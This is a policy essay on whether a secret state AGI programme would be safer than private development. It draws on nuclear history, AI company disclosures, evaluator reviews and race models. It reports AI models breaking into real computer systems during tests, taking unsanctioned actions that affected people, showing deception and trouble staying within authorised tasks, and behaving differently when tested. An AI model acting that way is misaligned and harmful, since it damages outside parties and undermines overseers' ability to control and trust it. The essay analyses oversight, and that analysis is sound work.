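The US Navy has kept its reactor designs secret since the 1950s, yet it has operated them for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme until 1982, made sure reactor operators understood their reactors. He personally interviewed every officer who applied. Recruits spent about six months studying reactor theory and another six operating a reactor on land before going to sea.

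Rickover also made it hard for managers to hide bad news. His representatives at laboratories and shipyards reported straight to headquarters, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote to him directly. Inspectors from outside each ship examined its crew regularly, and a crew that failed had to retrain before running the reactor again. Civilian reactor experts with security clearances reviewed new designs. The programme publishes yearly figures on workers' radiation doses and its radioactive releases, though outsiders mostly have to trust its measurements.

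The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended the naval programme as a model for NASA. It was impressed that the programme's managers sought out dissent and, when nobody disagreed, had to question the decision themselves. Since 1996 the programme had taught thousands of its staff about the mistakes behind the Challenger disaster.

Soviet submarines are a useful comparison because they used similar technology and were at least as secret. In July 1961 the cooling system failed on K-19, which had no proper backup. Eight of the men who improvised a backup died of radiation poisoning within three weeks. In 1985 ten people died when a submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok. Secrecy alone cannot explain the difference in safety, but the Soviet navy's rules may not explain all of it either, because the navy also had less money and was trying to catch up.

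Rickover's rules applied only to the reactors. The American nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe elsewhere in the boat burst. The Navy then introduced much stricter checks on the other parts of its submarines. The programme's engineers also knew how a reactor could fail and could test for it on land, an advantage that developers of a new technology may lack.

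### Keeping dangerous knowledge from others

Secrecy can also make the world safer by keeping a weapon from someone who would use it. Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) shows that American nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than soldiers. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, urged colleagues to stop publishing research on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, but in 1940 Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Publishing it might have shown the Germans that they were wrong about graphite.

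Secrecy also helped reveal the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. By 1945, thanks to spies such as Fuchs, Soviet leaders knew far more about the bomb than most of the workers enriching uranium for it at Oak Ridge.

### What to hide, and from whom

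Oppenheimer made Los Alamos more open internally than Groves wanted by insisting on a regular meeting where all the scientists could hear about one another's problems. The meeting helped them spot mistakes, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. A government that wants experts to check one another's work has to accept some risk of espionage, even if every reviewer has a clearance.

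At Oak Ridge, the Army had much less to lose by telling the workers. Physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 in 1940, so the Army was endangering its own staff to protect knowledge that German scientists could have read in a library. The naval programme instead taught its operators thoroughly about the machines whose design it hid from everyone else.

Independent reviewers are useful only if managers have to listen to them. The doctors at Trinity knew about the fallout, but they answered to Groves, whose priorities were winning the war and keeping the bomb secret. Rickover's inspectors, by contrast, could stop a crew from running its reactor. But his programme depended heavily on his own standards for over 30 years, and a government that copied its rules might not find another manager like him.

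Officials can sometimes warn the public without giving away the secret. Before Trinity, the Army had drafted a statement saying that gas shells might force some people to leave their homes temporarily. It could have used a similar false story to tell families to avoid fresh milk and rainwater for a few weeks, which would have reduced their exposure to fallout. In Sverdlovsk even a partial warning was difficult, because telling people they had breathed in anthrax would have revealed that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty it had signed banning biological weapons.

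## What would happen to AI safety work inside a state programme

AI companies face several checks that the Manhattan Project did not. Outside evaluators test their models, and some companies publish long reports on the risks. Employees can criticise their employer in public, states and individuals can sue, and managers can hold back a model that does badly in safety tests. Most of these checks are new, and many depend on the companies' goodwill. A closed state programme would weaken nearly all of them, but how much that would reduce safety depends on how well they work now.

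### Outside evaluation

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of separate claims so that reviewers can test each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a case about misalignment. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

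In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

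Their main reason for reassurance would not last long in a crash programme, which exists to make models much more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about the risk that AI would automate research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate a major field of research since its release. Reviewers of a secret programme's models would have no such public evidence, because nobody outside the programme would be using them.

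Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators into their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic required redactions in November's assessment of its research speed, but METR could at least tell readers that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

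OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes them but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Under one agreement, Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

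Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is not, because METR is small, shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and has only such power over Anthropic as the company could withdraw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but it has published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, and few other outsiders had the access to make it.

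A government could correct this weakness by giving evaluators a legal right of entry, but a closed programme would more likely keep them out or admit only people it had chosen and cleared. Merging the companies would also leave evaluators with no separate companies to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a company that was less careful than the others could look bad by comparison.

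### What companies disclose

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed one set of records, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

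Anthropic's explanation also changed. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, an account it later retreated from (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Critics could press the company on the difference because the incidents were public.

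A government body has publicly reported a similar failure. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so publishing the report exposed its own judgement to criticism. A state agency can therefore disclose an embarrassing incident, although the institute only tests models and had no deadline for building one.

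Anthropic's August risk report disclosed further failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the document, notes that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other failures, including a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

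The public version of a report can be more reassuring than the private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

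Staff in a closed programme would still write reports, but for officials who had promised results. Their managers would also be tempted to play down bad news, and no outsider could compare different versions of a report.

### Staff, courts and delayed releases

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Employees of a secret programme could hardly sign such a letter, and anyone who described a classified model to a journalist could go to prison. Employees could take concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but either might lack the expertise to judge a technical dispute.

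Companies have tried to silence people too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it, but journalists would find it much harder to expose a similar practice in a classified programme.

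Courts provide a slower check. In November California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years, but it can force a company to hand over internal documents. The US government is much harder to sue. The law shields many official decisions that involve policy judgement from lawsuits, which is why people exposed to fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests lost their case on appeal in 1987. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

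A company will sometimes delay a product for safety, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the problems included deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision probably delayed its next release by only a few weeks.

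OpenAI made this decision itself, and outsiders had little power to make it for the company. But customers give a company some reason for caution, because they may leave if a model deceives them. A state AGI programme may have no customers and no release to postpone. Its equivalent decision is whether to let a new model work inside the programme, where it could write code and run experiments.

Companies also have weak rules for their internal use of AI. Calvin complains that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal use. The latest version of the other no longer includes a promise to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks, regardless of what rivals did. Amodei defends both as necessary flexibility.

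### Why a state programme might be safer

The dropped promise illustrates the best argument for a single programme, which is that the leading American developers could pause without losing ground to one another if they all belonged to it. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows others how to develop AI responsibly, and he thinks this works much better if the company stays at the frontier. After AI companies signed the White House accord in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this cannot stop for long unless its competitors stop too.

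The programme might also have a large enough lead over China to take time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues do not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. A government that had justified the programme by the need to beat China would find it especially awkward to give up much of its lead.

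Better security would make it harder to steal a model's weights. Thieves could remove the model's safeguards, and the theft would erase the programme's lead. The same barriers would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic's test incidents required an internet connection that should not have been there, so a secure site with no physical link to the internet would have prevented them.

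A government can also order work to stop, whereas a company's managers have to consider investors who may want it to continue. But whoever has that power can also order the programme to continue, and a president who has promised AGI by a certain date is poorly placed to judge whether to delay it.

Some of these benefits do not require a merger. A law that made every American developer stop under the same conditions would also remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival. The companies could still watch one another, though the government would have to inspect several of them instead of one.

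### Fewer experts and more concentrated power

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo worried mainly that a company might build AGI while the public, and even most of its own staff, did not know how capable its systems had become. Only a small group could then work on aligning them. Its members would be under pressure and might talk one another into optimism, while most of the world's experts could not see the evidence. The same few people would also control a very powerful technology. A state programme would add criminal penalties to the corporate secrecy that worried Kokotajlo.

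The strength of this argument depends on how much outsiders could contribute. METR's reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weak reasoning, and its request for records led indirectly to the discovery of Anthropic's fourth break-in. But finding a flaw is easier than solving alignment, and many of the best-equipped alignment researchers already work inside the companies. A programme that hired all of them would lose less expertise than one that sent most of them away.

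Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, each can help to expose or resist misuse by another. Whoever commands a merged programme would control all the most advanced models. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligent system that gave a country a decisive advantage over other countries would give its controllers a comparable advantage at home. They add that a race would require the controllers to develop it quickly and in secret, without public input.

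A safety researcher who thinks their company is reckless can move to a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If the most advanced research were concentrated in a single state programme, researchers could only stay or leave that research altogether. Managers would have less reason to fear losing their best safety staff, and so less reason to listen to them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a US national project with three alternatives: lightly regulated private development, a world in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and an international ability to halt AI development. They think a national project would carry too great a risk of losing control of AI, starting a war or creating a lasting dictatorship, and they prefer the international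 halt. A halt is a stricter standard of comparison than today's companies, which they also consider extremely dangerous. Someone who thinks a halt is politically impossible could therefore accept much of their analysis and still prefer a national project to private competition.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between *n* teams to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

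A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skipping them.

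In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The winner's level then depends on what the teams know (and can never exceed 1):

- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, *s* = μ / (*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ (delta) is the winner's lead in capability over the next team.

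One case in the paper has two teams and full enmity. Suppose μ is 2. If the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, they take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety averages 2/3, so the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both know both capabilities, the chance rises to 42 per cent. When the race is close, the weaker team can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front.

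The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and three others, using the paper's formulas with μ still at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0% | 17% | 27% |

If each team knows only its own capability, cutting the number of bitter rivals from five to two halves the risk, which supports the case for a merger. But five developers who only mildly dislike losing to one another face a 17 per cent risk, while two bitter enemies face 33 per cent. A merger that turned commercial competition into a contest between hostile states could therefore double the risk despite leaving fewer teams.

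The formula for fully informed teams is consistent with Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead would leave room for safety, since doubling the lead, Δ, doubles the winner's precautions until they reach the maximum. But the leader has to know how far ahead it is. If both countries hide their progress, neither can be sure that it is ahead.

These results suggest that openness is not always safer. A company that publishes its models' scores tells its rivals how close the race is, which may lead those just behind to cut corners on safety. But openness can also reduce the danger. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of only 0.4, the danger falls from 82 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 73 per cent when both know everything.

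The model also leaves out the kinds of openness that matter most for safety. Its teams cannot show one another what precautions they are taking, agree to take more, or learn from one another's accidents. Publishing an incident report or a better alignment method may make everyone safer without revealing who is ahead, while publishing a better way to train models helps weaker teams catch up.

*AI 2040* proposes the most complete form of openness. In its recommended scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the 2016 model, adding so many teams and shrinking the lead would be disastrous. Larsen and colleagues avoid this by having governments enforce limits on the research, which is possible because all of it is public. Their case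 for full openness therefore depends on the agreement, and would be much weaker for a country that published everything while its rivals raced in secret.

### How a rival state might respond

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that, if so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the danger, if the project stayed secret despite its giant data centres, or if China expected to win the race, in which case the United States might lose it.

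They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers that neither race, and will race only if it expects the other to. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 3, and restraint while the other races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country will hold back, restraint is better when 10*p* is greater than 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 60 per cent. An announced crash programme would sharply lower the other country's estimate of *p*, and could start a race that neither wanted.

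The argument is weaker for a programme that aims only at AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, which would not give the first developer a decisive advantage. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so inspectors could verify a ban. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use similar chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

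In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that threats of sabotage would hold back any country that tried to dominate through AI, a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually bomb data centres. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke such attacks, even though it was meant to make them unnecessary. Its data centres would be too large to hide, and moving researchers to a secure site would reveal its purpose.

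Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack, because cyberattacks might not work and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless research. The danger would be greater if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan. Espionage might also make any advantage short-lived, which would reduce both the reward for racing and the reason to attack.

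Rendall and colleagues worry most about a race to the bottom on safety. AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and may change their behaviour, so developers need time to check whether good results are genuine. Apparent success could also make governments complacent. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese competition that its supporters cite as the reason for it.

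*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise on how American officials might react if China moved first. Participants learned from simulated intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible, and stressed that the government needed the capacity to do so.

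Participants' recommendations in the role-play depended on which danger they feared more. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Role-play cannot predict what a president would do, but it suggests that officials might launch a crash programme just when they were least willing to wait for a safety review.

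### Oversight inside a closed programme

Forethought recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than making a centralised project more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes rules for companies that could serve as a starting point. Developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

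Amodei's rules assume that the government is separate from the developer. In a state programme, the government would be regulating itself. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split those jobs between two agencies in the mid-1970s. An AI programme would need a safety authority whose head did not report to the programme's director and got no credit when the programme met its deadline.

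The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a useful precedent for overseeing secret work. Congress created it in 1988 to review safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. The board is independent of the Department of Energy, its staff can see classified information, and it publishes many of its findings. But the board can only make recommendations. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted the board's access to people and information, and Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal rights.

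Unlike this board, an AI authority would need the power to halt work. The law could require the programme to get the authority's approval before it trained a much more capable model or used one internally, and to wait until the authority had finished its review. A president would probably insist on being able to overrule the authority. Congress could at least require the president to give written reasons and notify a committee immediately, which would make it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

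Outside evaluators could work in a secret programme if the authority, rather than the programme, chose and paid them. They would need security clearances, which would exclude many foreign experts and take time to arrange. They could write a full classified report for Congress and a short public one. The public version could follow METR's practice and state whether the government had removed evidence that mattered to the conclusions, so that readers would know how far they were still relying on the evaluators' word.

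Staff would also need a safe way to report problems to the authority and to Congress. They would need protection against losing their clearance as well as their job, because a manager could end someone's career by having their clearance withdrawn. The authority would need a say in decisions to withdraw clearances. Inspectors general already receive complaints from people in secret work, but their independence is limited. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A fixed term and strict legal grounds for removal would give the head of the authority somewhat more protection.

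Amodei's waiting period gives an idea of how long these rules could delay a programme. If a programme built two much stronger models on the way to AGI and waited 60 to 90 days after each, the waits would add four to six months. That could cancel all the time a successful merger might save on a three-year goal. If private companies had to wait as long, however, the waits would not make the programme fall behind them, and researchers could use the time to test the model.

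Congress would find it much easier to create such an authority before a crisis. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy under which the United States would build regulatory expertise, ways to verify international agreements and emergency plans now, before it knows which course it will need. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country is instead devoting almost all its resources to speed. An authority that already had staff with security clearances and a legal right to enter laboratories could start work on the first day of a crash programme, whereas a new one might still be hiring when the programme trained its first large model.
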